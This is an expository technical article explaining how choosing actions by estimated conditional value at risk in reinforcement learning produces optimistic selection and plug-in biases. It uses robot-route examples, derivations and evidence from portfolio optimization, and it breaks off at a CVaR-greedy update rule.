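# The optimizer's curse in risk-averse reinforcement learning: choosing actions by estimated tail risk

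## Return distributions, CVaR and the optimizer's curse

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot's control program, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A risk-averse agent prefers actions whose bad outcomes are mild, even if they earn less on average. For example, a delivery robot might be able to reach its destination by a service road or by one of several shortcuts through a loading yard. Every trip by road takes about the same time. The shortcuts are faster, but one shortcut trip in ten ends in a crash, so a risk-averse robot should take the road.

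But the robot doesn't know the crash rates and has to estimate them from a limited number of trips. If ten trips through one shortcut happened to pass without a crash, that shortcut looks both fast and safe, so a rule that picks the route whose bad outcomes look mildest will choose it. Such a rule favours routes whose danger the robot has underestimated. Even if the estimate for each route is right on average, the estimate for the chosen route is too optimistic. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. A version of it is well known in ordinary reinforcement learning, which uses only averages. In risk-averse reinforcement learning, it affects the estimates of rare, bad outcomes, where data are scarcest.

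### Returns, critics and return distributions

At each step the agent finds itself in a state $s$ (for the robot, its position and surroundings) and takes an action $a$. The environment responds with a reward and a new state $s'$. A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions: it assigns to each state an action, or a set of probabilities over actions. The return is the discounted sum of rewards from a state and action onward,

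$$Z^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R_t ,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Higher returns are better. The same action in the same state can lead to different returns, because rewards, next states and later actions may all involve chance. $Z$ is therefore a random quantity with a distribution, the return distribution, and its mean is the action's value, $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$.

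A critic is the learned model, usually a neural network, that estimates $Q$ or the whole distribution of $Z$. Most critics learn before the trip ends. After a single step with reward $r$, the training procedure moves the estimate for $(s,a)$ towards the Bellman target, which is $r$ plus the critic's own discounted estimate for the next state. In Q-learning, the classic algorithm of this kind, the target is $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, which assumes that the agent will next take the action with the highest estimate.

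The same recursion holds for whole distributions. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, built a practical algorithm on the equation

$$Z(s,a) \stackrel{D}{=} R(s,a) + \gamma Z(S',A'),$$

in which the sign $\stackrel{D}{=}$ means that both sides have the same distribution. To form a target, the algorithm takes the estimated return distribution at the next state, shrinks it by $\gamma$ and shifts it by the reward. No network can output an arbitrary distribution, so each method needs some way of representing one, and three representations account for much of the later work.

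C51, the algorithm from that 2017 paper, uses evenly spaced return values (51 in the standard version) between a preset minimum and maximum, and its network learns a probability for each. After discounting and adding the reward, the target values no longer line up with the fixed ones, so the algorithm splits each target value's probability between the two nearest fixed values. It counts any return below the preset minimum as the minimum. For a risk-averse agent this is a fault in its own right, because the agent treats a crash worse than the designer foresaw as if it had only the minimum return.

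QR-DQN, introduced in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017), instead gives each of the critic's $N$ points, called atoms, the same probability, $1/N$, and learns where they lie. With ten atoms, the lowest should settle at the 5% quantile of the return (the value that only 5% of returns fall below), the next at the 15% quantile, and so on. The network learns these positions by minimizing an asymmetric loss. For the lowest atom, the loss is 0.95 for each unit by which the atom lies above a sampled target and 0.05 for each unit by which it lies below, so the average loss is smallest where 5% of the targets are lower. Only about one target in twenty falls below that atom, so its position depends on few observations.

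*Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) introduced the implicit quantile network (IQN). The network takes any quantile level $\tau$ between 0 and 1 as an input, rather than using a fixed set of levels, and outputs the return at that quantile. An agent can then base its actions on any part of the return distribution by evaluating the network only at levels in that part.

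### Conditional value at risk

Two actions can have the same mean return but very different risks, a point *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes about robotics and finance. Suppose ten equally likely trips by a service road return 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 8 and 8, while ten equally likely trips by a shortcut return 10 nine times and −20 once. Both routes average 7, so an agent that compares only means is indifferent between them.

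Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, compares the bad ends. At level $\alpha$ it is the average return over the worst $\alpha$ fraction of outcomes:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(Z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{0}^{\alpha} F_Z^{-1}(u)\,du ,$$

where $F_Z^{-1}(u)$ is the $u$-quantile of the return. At $\alpha = 0.2$ the worst fifth of ten outcomes is the worst two, so the road scores 6 and the shortcut scores $(-20+10)/2 = -5$. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the shortcut scores −20, and at $\alpha = 1$ CVaR is simply the mean. If the fraction cuts through an outcome, only the part inside counts: at $\alpha = 0.15$ the shortcut's crash enters in full and the next outcome at half weight, which gives −10. Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019), in *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, motivate the measure with a patient facing a knee replacement, who will have the operation once or twice in a lifetime and has little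 use for the average over hundreds of operations.

They use an equivalent formula, which goes back to Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(Z) = \sup_{\nu}\left\{\nu - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\nu - Z)^{+}\big]\right\}.$$

Here the formula takes a trial threshold $\nu$ and subtracts the average shortfall below it, multiplied by $1/\alpha$. For the shortcut at $\alpha = 0.2$, the best threshold is 10. The average shortfall is a tenth of 30, or 3, and $10 - 3/0.2$ is again −5. Many papers describe CVaR as the mean return given that the return is at or below its $\alpha$-quantile. This is correct for continuous distributions but can fail when single values have positive probability. The shortcut's 20% quantile is 10, and every outcome is at or below 10, so this description would give 7, the ordinary mean. The difference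 matters in practice because learned critics represent returns by a finite number of points.

Which tail CVaR should average also depends on whether the quantity is a return or a cost. Some agents have a second critic, a cost critic, which estimates accumulated safety cost. Lower costs are better, so CVaR at level $\alpha$ is the average over the highest $\alpha$ fraction of costs. If a shortcut costs 0 on nine trips and 30 on the tenth, its cost CVaR at 0.2 is 15. Averaging the highest returns would instead favor risk; *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) calls this optimistic CVaR and treats it separately. The meaning of $\alpha$ also varies between papers, and sometimes within one. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) first defines CVaR over the highest $\alpha$ fraction of costs and then gives a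 weighting that covers the highest $1-\alpha$. From here on, $\alpha$ is the size of the bad tail.

A distributional critic makes CVaR easy to compute. With QR-DQN, the agent averages the lowest $\alpha N$ of the $N$ atoms; with IQN, it samples quantile levels between 0 and $\alpha$ and averages the network's outputs. *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* tests this at $\alpha = 0.1$ on six Atari games. The risk-averse agent scored clearly higher than the ordinary agent on Asterix and Assault and somewhat lower on Q\*bert and Space Invaders. These were average scores, so they don't show whether the low quantiles used to choose actions were accurate.

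### The optimizer's curse

James Smith and Robert Winkler named the optimizer's curse in a 2006 article in *Management Science*. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their simplest example. A decision maker compares three options that are all worth zero. Each estimate is correct on average but has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The decision maker picks the option with the highest estimate, which averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 85% of the standard deviation of the errors.

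More options make it worse, at a slowing rate: 0.56 with two, 1.03 with four, 1.54 with ten. Real differences between the options make it milder, because the best option then wins more often on merit, and its own estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler computed this for three options with true values a fixed distance apart, but a fault in their simulation made the disappointment fade much too fast. The 2006 article gave 0.22 for options one unit apart. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to* the article, raised that figure to 0.54. The corrected values are these:

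| Distance between true values | Expected disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

The lecture notes still use the old figures, and other accounts that rely on the article alone may too. The correction matters for anyone who hopes that clear differences between actions will remove the problem, because nearly two thirds of the disappointment remains when the actions are one error standard deviation apart.

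Nothing in the effect depends on normal errors. Write $\mu_i$ for the true value of option $i$, $V_i$ for its estimate, and $i^*$ for the option with the highest estimate. Each estimate is unbiased, so $\mathbb{E}[V_i] = \mu_i$. The maximum of several numbers is a convex function of them, and Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the averages. Hence

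$$\mathbb{E}[V_{i^*}] = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_i V_i\big] \;\ge\; \max_i \mathbb{E}[V_i] = \max_i \mu_i \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\mu_{i^*}] .$$

The left inequality holds because maximization favors overestimated options, and the right one because the agent sometimes picks an option that is not the best. Together they show that the selection bias, the expected gap between the chosen option's estimate and its true value, is never negative, and that it is positive whenever errors can change which option is chosen. The same argument applies to costs, with a minimum in place of the maximum. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023) note in *Optimizer's Information Criterion* that a decision that minimizes cost on a sample will on average cost more than the sample indicated.

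Suppose two options are both worth zero, and each estimate is +1 or −1 with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is +1 three times in four, so the higher estimate averages 0.5. If the errors always coincide, the higher estimate averages zero and there is no bias. The optimizer's curse therefore comes only from the part of the error that differs between options. A neural critic computes the values of all actions from largely shared weights, so some of its error is probably common to all actions and does not contribute to the curse, but the rest does.

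Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, had found the same effect inside Q-learning thirteen years before it had its name. They supposed that a function approximator, such as a neural network, adds to each action value an independent error spread evenly between $-\varepsilon$ and $+\varepsilon$. The Bellman target contains a maximum over actions, and the maximum picks out the positive errors. If all $n$ actions in the next state have the same true value, the target is too high on average by

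$$\gamma\,\varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1} .$$

With three actions and errors of unit variance ($\varepsilon = \sqrt{3}$), this comes to 0.87 before discounting, close to Smith and Winkler's 0.85 for normal errors. Thrun and Schwartz expected the bias to be near this maximum in fine-grained navigation, such as the delivery robot's, where many movements lead to about equally good places. They expected it to be near zero in board games, where few moves are good.

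Function approximation is one source of such errors. In *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics*, Kuznetsov, Shvechikov and colleagues (2020) also attribute them to randomness in the environment and to the continual change of the policy, which makes old estimates outdated. The inequality holds regardless of where the errors come from.

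### From the mean to the lower tail

A risk-averse agent replaces the mean by CVaR in the choice of action:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_{\alpha}(s,a),$$

where the hat marks an estimate. Keramati and colleagues use this rule both to act and to choose the next action inside the Bellman target. (It does not in general maximize the CVaR of the whole trip, since the best action for that purpose can depend on the rewards already collected. This is a separate flaw, and perfect estimates would not cure it.) The argument from Jensen's inequality never used the fact that $\mu_i$ was a mean return. Put the true CVaR of each action in its place, and it follows that unbiased estimates of CVaR yield a chosen action whose tail is, on average, worse than its estimate. The estimated CVaR of the chosen action minus its true CVaR is the risk underestimate; a positive value means hidden danger.

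The robot's routes show how large it can be. Suppose that $\alpha = 0.2$ and that the robot knows the road has a CVaR of 6 and has tried each of five shortcuts ten times. Every shortcut has a true CVaR of −5. A shortcut with one crash in its ten trips gets an estimate of −5, and one with more crashes gets −20, so the robot avoids both. But with probability $0.9^{10}$, about 35%, all ten trips pass without a crash and the estimate is 10. With one shortcut on offer, the robot therefore makes the wrong choice about one time in three. With five, the chance that at least one has no crashes rises to 88%, and the robot then takes such a shortcut, expecting an average return of 10 in the worst fifth of cases when the true average is −5. Part of this overestimate arises because CVaR estimates from small samples tend to be too high even when there is only one option.

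### Outcome randomness and estimation uncertainty

A risk-averse agent can fall into this trap because its caution concerns only one of two kinds of uncertainty. The shortcut's one-in-ten crash rate is outcome randomness, or aleatoric uncertainty, which remains however many trips the robot makes. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) attributes this kind to chance in the rewards, in the transitions between states and in the policy's own choices. The other kind is estimation uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, such as not knowing after ten clean trips whether the crash rate is one in ten or zero. It comes from limited data or an imperfect fit, and more trips reduce it. For example, a shortcut with a one-in-ten crash rate has only about a 0.5% chance of fifty clean trips.

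A return distribution describes aleatoric uncertainty. Bellemare and colleagues wrote in 2017 that $Z$ captures the randomness of the agent's interactions with its environment, not uncertainty about the environment, and the QR-DQN and IQN papers repeat the warning. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes risk-sensitive reinforcement learning as traditionally focused on aleatoric randomness. CVaR computed from a learned return distribution takes the worst part of that distribution as given, so errors there carry over into the CVaR estimate.

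Making the robot more risk-averse does not help either. The shortcut's ten lucky returns of 10 have a CVaR of 10 at every level, so lowering $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 0.01 leaves its estimate unchanged, while the estimate for the road falls or stays the same. Greater aversion to outcome randomness can therefore push the robot further towards the route it knows least about. Guarding against estimation uncertainty requires a measure of how far the estimate may be off, which a single learned distribution does not provide.

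### When the curse changes the choice

The curse inflates the winner's estimate whenever errors can alter the ranking. Whether it also leads to a worse choice than the data allowed is a separate matter. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate with some scepticism and combine it with a prior expectation. Suppose that actions in general have values scattered normally around $m$ with variance $s^2$, and that estimate $V_i$ has a normal error with variance $\sigma_i^2$. The best guess at the true value is then

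$$m + \frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma_i^2}\,(V_i - m).$$

Every estimate moves towards $m$, and noisier ones move a larger fraction of the way. If all the errors have the same variance, the estimates shrink by the same factor and keep their order, so the agent should choose the same action but expect less from it. With unequal variances, the order can change. Suppose $m = 0$ and $s = 1$. An estimate of 1.0 with an error standard deviation of 0.5 shrinks to 0.8, while an estimate of 1.5 with an error standard deviation of 2 shrinks to 0.3, so an agent that compared the raw estimates would choose the wrong action. Ben-Haim objects that this remedy requires probability distributions that often nobody has.

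An inflated CVaR estimate can do harm even when it doesn't change which action the agent chooses. A robot programmed to stop and call for help when its best route has a CVaR below zero will drive on if the error lifts the estimate to zero or above, and training may copy the inflated estimate into the targets for earlier states. CVaR estimates are also unlikely to be equally reliable across actions. Agents try some actions thousands of times and others hardly at all, and for the same number of trials, the estimate is least reliable where losses are rare and severe. The road and the lucky shortcut differ both in how often they have been tried and in how rare and severe their losses are, and ranking them by estimated CVaR alone ignores these differences.

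## Calculating the bias in a single choice between actions

When the robot picks the shortcut with the highest estimated CVaR, that estimate is too high on average for two reasons, and with only ten trips per shortcut both effects are easy to calculate exactly. Every shortcut has a true CVaR of −5 at $\alpha = 0.2$. The estimate for any one shortcut is 10 with probability 0.35 (no crash), −5 with probability 0.39 (one crash) and −20 with probability 0.26 (two or more), which averages −3.7. This average is already 1.3 too high before the robot chooses, an excess called the plug-in bias, which arises because the robot applies a formula meant for the whole distribution to a finite sample. The highest of five such estimates averages 8.2, so choosing among five shortcuts adds another 12. This larger part is the selection bias, or optimizer's curse.

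Correcting either the selection bias or the plug-in bias need not remove the other. *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* (2024) distinguishes the two for entropic risk, which weights large losses exponentially. The correction that Iyengar and colleagues designed for the optimizer's curse still underestimated the true entropic risk, because it relies on the same finite sample. Likewise, if the robot re-estimated the risk of the chosen shortcut from ten fresh trips, the selection bias would disappear but the plug-in bias would remain.

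### Plug-in bias

The plug-in bias follows from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. For $n$ observed returns $Z_1, \dots, Z_n$, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_{\alpha} = \max_{\nu}\left\{\nu - \frac{1}{n\alpha}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\nu - Z_i)^{+}\right\}.$$

For any fixed threshold $\nu$, the expression in braces is correct on average. But the estimate uses the threshold that is best for this sample, so the inequality behind the optimizer's curse applies, with thresholds in place of actions. Agrawal, Koolen and Juneja (2020), in *Optimal Best-Arm Identification Methods for Tail-Risk Measures*, describe the same property for costs, where CVaR is a minimum of linear functions of the distribution and therefore concave. Estimated CVaR is thus too low on average for costs and too high for returns.

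How large the bias is depends on how freely the threshold can move. Let $q$ be the true $\alpha$-quantile and $f(q)$ the probability density of returns there. Near $q$, the true expression looks like an upside-down parabola with curvature $f(q)/\alpha$. Sampling noise tilts it by a random slope with mean zero and variance $(1-\alpha)/(n\alpha)$. Moving the threshold to the top of the tilted parabola gains half the squared slope divided by the curvature, so on average

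$$\text{plug-in bias} \approx \frac{1-\alpha}{2\,n\,f(q)} .$$

The bias is inversely proportional to the number of episodes and is large when the density at the quantile is small, as it typically is in the far tail.

Dentcheva and Lin (2021), in *Bias Reduction in Sample-Based Optimization*, simulated the estimate 1,000 times for normally distributed costs at $\alpha = 0.05$. They found a bias of 0.051 standard deviations of the costs with 100 observations, 0.024 with 200 and 0.010 with 500. The approximation gives 0.046, 0.023 and 0.009.

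They also tried to remove the bias by smoothing, which spreads each observation over a small interval around its value. This always raises the estimated cost CVaR, because the excess over a threshold is a convex function of the cost. The width of the interval is hard to choose. With a standard rule for the width, smoothing removed almost all the bias at 100 observations. At 500 observations the same rule overcorrected, leaving a pessimistic bias larger than the original optimistic one. Smoothing didn't increase the variance of the estimates in any of these runs, so a badly chosen width did harm only through the bias.

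### Standard error and selection bias

Selection bias depends on how much the estimates scatter. At $\nu = q$ the true expression is flat, so a small error in the threshold hardly changes its value. In a large sample one can therefore treat the threshold as known. The estimate is then an average of $n$ terms of the form $q - (q - Z_i)^{+}/\alpha$, and its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_{\alpha}\big) \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big((q-Z)^{+}\big)}{n\,\alpha^{2}} .$$

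The errors also approach a normal distribution as $n$ grows. *Performance-based regularization in mean-CVaR portfolio optimization* (2011) proves this for independent observations with a smooth density and a finite second moment. Reducing $\alpha$ increases the error somewhat less than the $\alpha^2$ in the denominator alone would, because the variance in the numerator shrinks as $\alpha$ does. For a given shape of tail, the standard error is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{n\alpha}$, where $n\alpha$ is the number of episodes that fall in the tail.

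Suppose $m$ actions have the same true CVaR and their estimates have independent normal errors with standard error $\sigma$. The selection bias is then $\sigma d_m$, where $d_m$ is the expected maximum of $m$ standard normal variables. This is the multiplier from Smith and Winkler's setting, and it is 1.54 for ten actions. Quadrupling the data halves this bias but cuts the plug-in bias to a quarter.

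Both rates follow from a general result that Dentcheva and Lin cite. The optimistic bias in an optimization problem's estimated optimum shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$ if the problem has a single best solution, and only as $1/\sqrt{n}$ if several solutions tie. A continuous return distribution has one best threshold, but many actions may be equally good.

### Ten identical actions

Suppose an agent has ten actions whose returns all follow a standard normal distribution, and 100 complete, independent episodes of each. At $\alpha = 0.05$ the quantile is −1.645 and the true CVaR is −2.06. The variance formula gives a standard error of 0.247 per action, as does Dentcheva and Lin's simulated variance when converted to the same units.

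Multiplying the standard error by 1.54 gives a selection bias of 0.38, or 18% of the true figure. The plug-in bias adds about 0.05. The agent therefore estimates an average return of about −1.63 in the worst twentieth of episodes, when the true average is −2.06. Choosing by the mean would have given a standard error of 0.10 and a selection bias of 0.15, with no plug-in bias. On the same data, choosing by the tail makes the selection bias about two and a half times as large.

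The figure of 0.38 is slightly too high. Each estimate is the average of only five returns, and an unusually bad episode can pull that average down further than an unusually good one can push it up. The errors are therefore skewed downwards, so the best of ten estimates lies a little less than 1.54 standard errors above the mean.

### A rare disaster

The normal approximation fails when the losses that matter are rare and large. Suppose that each of ten actions returns 0 in 99% of episodes and −100 in the other 1%. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the worst 5% of episodes consists of the 1% that return −100 and another 4% that return 0, so the true CVaR of each action is −20.

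After 100 episodes, an action has had no disasters with probability $0.99^{100}$, or 0.37, and its estimated CVaR is then 0. One disaster gives an estimate of −20, two give −40, and so on. For a single action these estimates average almost exactly −20, so there is almost no plug-in bias. But the probability that at least one of the ten actions has had no disasters is 0.99. The agent therefore almost always picks an action whose estimated CVaR is 0, and nearly all of the resulting error of 20 is selection bias.

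The variance formula gives a standard error of 19.9 here, and multiplying it by 1.54 would predict a bias of 31, which is impossible because no estimate can exceed 0. Exact probabilities are therefore safer than the formula whenever the expected number of disasters in the data is small. They also show that the bias shrinks slowly as data are added. With 500 episodes per action, only about 6% of agents would see no disasters for at least one of the ten actions, but the chosen action's estimate would still average −7.7.

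Estimators that average only the outcomes beyond a fixed threshold, and return zero if there are none, are biased even when there is no choice between actions. *Rare event simulation for electronic circuit design* (2021) proves that the bias of one such estimator equals the true average beyond the threshold times the probability of observing no outcome there. In the example, the average disaster costs 100 and a record of 100 episodes contains no disasters 37% of the time, so the estimated severity would average 63.

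No sample size is large enough for every distribution. Agrawal and colleagues study algorithms that sample several options and must identify, with a guaranteed probability, the one with the lowest CVaR. Without limits on the possible distributions, any such algorithm needs an infinite number of samples on average, because a tiny probability of an enormous loss can raise an option's CVaR by any amount while being almost undetectable in the data. The researchers make this number finite by assuming a known bound on a moment of the losses of slightly higher order than the mean, though they acknowledge that the bound cannot be learned from data alone.

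In reinforcement learning, bounded rewards also bound the return, which cannot exceed the largest reward divided by $1-\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that bound is a hundred times the largest reward, so a guarantee based on it may still require a great many episodes. An agent could also consider every disaster rate compatible with its record (a credal set) rather than rely on the observed rate alone. A disaster rate of 3% would produce no disasters in 100 episodes about one time in twenty, and it would put the true CVaR at −60.

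### What makes the bias larger or smaller

The size of the tail matters even for well-behaved returns. The following values come from the formulas above, for ten identical actions with standard normal returns and 1,000 episodes each:

| $\alpha$ | True CVaR | Standard error | Selection bias | Plug-in bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the mean) | 0 | 0.032 | 0.049 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −1.40 | 0.048 | 0.074 | 0.001 |
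| 0.05 | −2.06 | 0.078 | 0.120 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | −2.67 | 0.145 | 0.223 | 0.019 |

As $\alpha$ falls from 0.2 to 0.01, the true CVaR roughly doubles in magnitude and the selection bias triples. The effect is stronger in the rare-disaster example, where the true CVaR at $\alpha = 0.01$ is −100 but a sample with no disasters still gives an estimate of 0.

Heavier tails raise the standard error much more than they raise the risk itself. If the returns follow a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same variance as the normal returns, the true CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$ moves only from −2.06 to −2.24, but the large-sample standard error triples. In small samples the errors also become lopsided, much as in the rare-disaster example. Most samples contain none of the worst outcomes and give estimates that are somewhat too optimistic. A few contain one and give estimates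 that are far too pessimistic, and choosing the best estimate discards these.

A parametric model of the tail can reduce this noise. *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* (2021) fits a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to the losses beyond a high threshold and corrects for the error of that approximation. On heavy-tailed distributions, this estimate was markedly more accurate than the plain sample average. But the method extrapolates from moderately bad outcomes to very bad ones, so it cannot detect a disaster if the milder losses show no sign of it.

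The selection bias grows slowly with the number of actions. With 100 episodes per action and $\alpha = 0.05$, the formula gives a bias of 0.14 for two actions, 0.38 for ten, 0.62 for a hundred and 0.80 for a thousand. If the errors of every pair of estimates have correlation $\rho$, the selection bias is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. For ten actions, a correlation of 0.5 reduces it from 0.38 to 0.27, and a correlation of 0.9 reduces it to 0.12. Correlation does not change the plug-in bias, which is present in every estimate.

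When actions have unequal amounts of data, the agent can favor the one with the least. Suppose that nine of the ten identical actions have 10,000 episodes each and the tenth has only 100. The nine estimates all lie close to −2.06, while the tenth has a standard error ten times as large. Sampling error alone makes the tenth estimate the highest about 44% of the time, compared with 10% if all the actions had equal data. The plug-in bias raises this to about half because it noticeably lifts only the tenth estimate, whereas with equal data it lifted all ten alike and left their order unchanged. The agent overestimates the CVaR of its chosen action by roughly 0.2 when it picks the tenth, but the error is small when it picks any other.

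### Evidence from portfolio choice

Investors also choose portfolios by estimated CVaR, and finance researchers have measured how the chosen portfolios perform. Lim, Shanthikumar and Vahn (2009), in *Fragility of CVaR in portfolio optimization*, simulated an investor who divides money among five assets to minimize the estimated CVaR of monthly losses at $\alpha = 0.01$. They based the assets on five American stock indices and generated returns from three model markets. In the first, returns were normally distributed. In the other two, a common shock hit all the assets in 5% of months, with an exponential tail in one market and a heavier power-law tail in the other.

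For each market and each length of history they simulated 50 data sets, let the investor choose, and compared the estimated CVaR of the chosen portfolio with its true value. They did the same for an investor who minimized variance. The ranges across the 50 data sets, in percent of the money invested, were these:

| Market | Months of data | Estimated CVaR, minimizing CVaR | True CVaR, minimizing CVaR | True CVaR, minimizing variance |
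|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 50 | 1.7–3.8 | 4.7–7.2 | 4.7–5.6 |
| Normal | 400 | 3.8–5.0 | 4.6–5.6 | 4.6–4.7 |
| Exponential shocks | 50 | 1.9–47.1 | 22.0–111.2 | 23.0–23.9 |
| Exponential shocks | 400 | 12.4–34.4 | 21.9–28.8 | 23.4–23.8 |
| Power-law shocks | 50 | 2.6–6.9 | 10.4–27.6 | 9.9–21.5 |
| Power-law shocks | 400 | 5.6–9.5 | 9.9–11.8 | 9.8–15.8 |

With 50 months of data, even the most pessimistic of the 50 estimates was below the lowest true value, both for normal returns and for power-law shocks. At $\alpha = 0.01$, the worst 1% of 50 months is only half an observation, so the estimate is the loss in the worst month. About 8% of 50-month histories contain no shock, and an investor with such a history has no evidence that shocks exist.

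To separate the two biases, Lim and colleagues also compared the estimated and true CVaR of randomly drawn portfolios. The estimates were slightly too low, as expected from plug-in bias. Optimizing the portfolios made the underestimation clearly worse. In this experiment, as in the calculation for ten identical actions, selection caused more of the error than plug-in bias did.

The last column of the table shows that, with 50 months of data, the investor who minimized variance generally ended up with less tail risk than the one who minimized estimated CVaR. The variance estimate is much less noisy because it uses every month. But this advantage depends on the market. In the normal market the two criteria agree in theory, and in the shock markets the same shock hits every asset. With power-law shocks and 400 months, minimizing CVaR did better at limiting the worst cases. These results don't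 justify substituting variance for CVaR where actions have the same variance but very different tails.

Caccioli, Kondor and Papp (2015), in *Portfolio Optimization under Expected Shortfall*, calculated how much data would be enough for large portfolios (expected shortfall is another name for CVaR). They assumed independent, identical, normally distributed assets, for which the best portfolio holds equal amounts of each. They compared the true risk of the portfolio chosen on a finite sample with that of the best portfolio. Their method comes from statistical physics and lacks a rigorous proof in this setting, but simulations agreed with it.

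At $\alpha = 0.025$, an investor with 100 assets needs about 3,500 observations (14 years of daily data) for the chosen portfolio's true risk to be within 10% of the minimum, and 7,200 (29 years) for it to be within 5%. When returns were simulated from a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the investor needed about 3.7 times as many observations for the same 5% error. An investor who knew that returns were normal and estimated only their parameters would need 682 observations for 10%, or almost three years of daily data.

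These percentages measure how much worse the chosen portfolio is than the best one, not how far the investor underestimates its risk. The calculation also covers the in-sample estimate, the risk computed from the same data used to choose the portfolio. As the number of observations falls towards about twice the number of assets, the true risk of the chosen portfolio grows without limit while the in-sample estimate goes to zero.

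Kondor and Varga-Haszonits (2008), in *Feasibility of Portfolio Optimization under Coherent Risk Measures*, explain why estimated risk can have no lower limit. If one asset happens to beat another in every observed period, buying the winner and selling the loser short never loses money in the sample, and the estimated risk keeps falling as the positions grow. For risk defined as the single worst loss, they give the exact probability that the estimate has no lower limit. With five assets and ten periods, it is about one in four. Kondor (2014), in *Estimation Error of Expected Shortfall*, attributes the problem to looking only at losses, not to any special property of CVaR, and recommends penalizing extreme positions.

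An agent with ten actions cannot take unlimited positions, so its estimated risk won't diverge in this way. But limiting positions does not remove the underlying problem. Kondor and Varga-Haszonits point out that the investor then takes the largest allowed position in whichever asset happened to dominate the others in the sample, and may switch to another when the next sample arrives. A robot does the same when it switches to whichever shortcut currently has no recorded failures.

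### When ranking by estimated tail risk fails

So far the actions have mostly been equally good, so the agent's forecast was inaccurate but its choice was no worse than the alternatives. When the actions differ, noise can also make the agent choose a worse one. Suppose that one of the ten actions in the rare-disaster example has a disaster rate of 0.5% instead of 1%, so that its true CVaR is −10 instead of −20. After 100 episodes each, about four of the ten actions have had no disasters and tie with an estimated CVaR of zero. An agent that breaks ties at random picks the safer action only about one time in six.

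Ahn and Kim (2025), in *Data-Driven Sequential Sampling for Tail Risk Mitigation*, analyze this problem for heavy-tailed losses. A decision maker divides a fixed budget of simulated episodes among several options to find the one with the least tail risk. The naive rule estimates the risk measure for each option and picks the option with the lowest estimate. Ahn and Kim let the tail become more extreme as the budget grows and ask how often the naive rule picks the wrong option.

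The probability of a false selection depends on the risk measure. It tends to 1 if the decision maker compares actions by the probability of exceeding a threshold, or by the expected excess over it, and the threshold rises fast enough. This limit overstates how poor the selection is, because a tie with the best action counts as a false selection. In the limit, the best action and at least one rival have no observed losses beyond the threshold, so both estimates are zero. By the same definition, the naive rule fails 99% of the time in the example with one safer action, although breaking ties at random would still pick that action more often than choosing among all the actions at random.

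The result is milder for CVaR. When the tail fraction $\alpha$ shrinks faster than about one over the square root of the budget, the naive rule makes more errors than an alternative proposed by Ahn and Kim, but the naive rule's error rate may still fall to zero. The alternative compares tail indices, which measure how slowly the probability of a loss declines as the loss grows. For a sufficiently extreme tail, the option with the smallest index also has the smallest CVaR. To estimate each index, Ahn and Kim take all losses above a moderate threshold, divide each by the threshold, and average the logarithms. This uses many more observations than the extreme tail contains.

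If two options share the smallest tail index, the rule cannot distinguish them by their estimated indices, and the probability of a false selection stays at one half or more however large the budget. Ahn and Kim therefore give a second version that combines the index with a moderate quantile and extrapolates to the extreme quantile. Both versions assume that losses have power-law tails. Losses cannot strictly have such tails when rewards are bounded, so for a reinforcement learning agent the method is at best an approximation over the range of losses that can occur. It would not help with the ten disaster-prone actions either, because their moderate losses are all zero and contain no information about the disaster.

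## How training carries the error from one estimate to the next

The calculations so far treated each choice in isolation and took every estimate from complete episodes. Most critics instead learn by bootstrapping, which computes the training target for one state from the critic's own estimate for the next state. An error in the estimate for a shortcut therefore spreads to every earlier state from which the robot plans to take that shortcut, even if the robot has passed through those states thousands of times.

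### One CVaR-greedy update

Suppose a quantile critic has $N$ atoms, $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_N$, for each state and action. After the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, the usual risk-averse update computes

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a'} \widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_{\alpha}(s',a'), \qquad \text{target}_j = r + \gamma\,\theta_j(s',a^{*}) \quad \text{for } j = 1,\dots,N .$$

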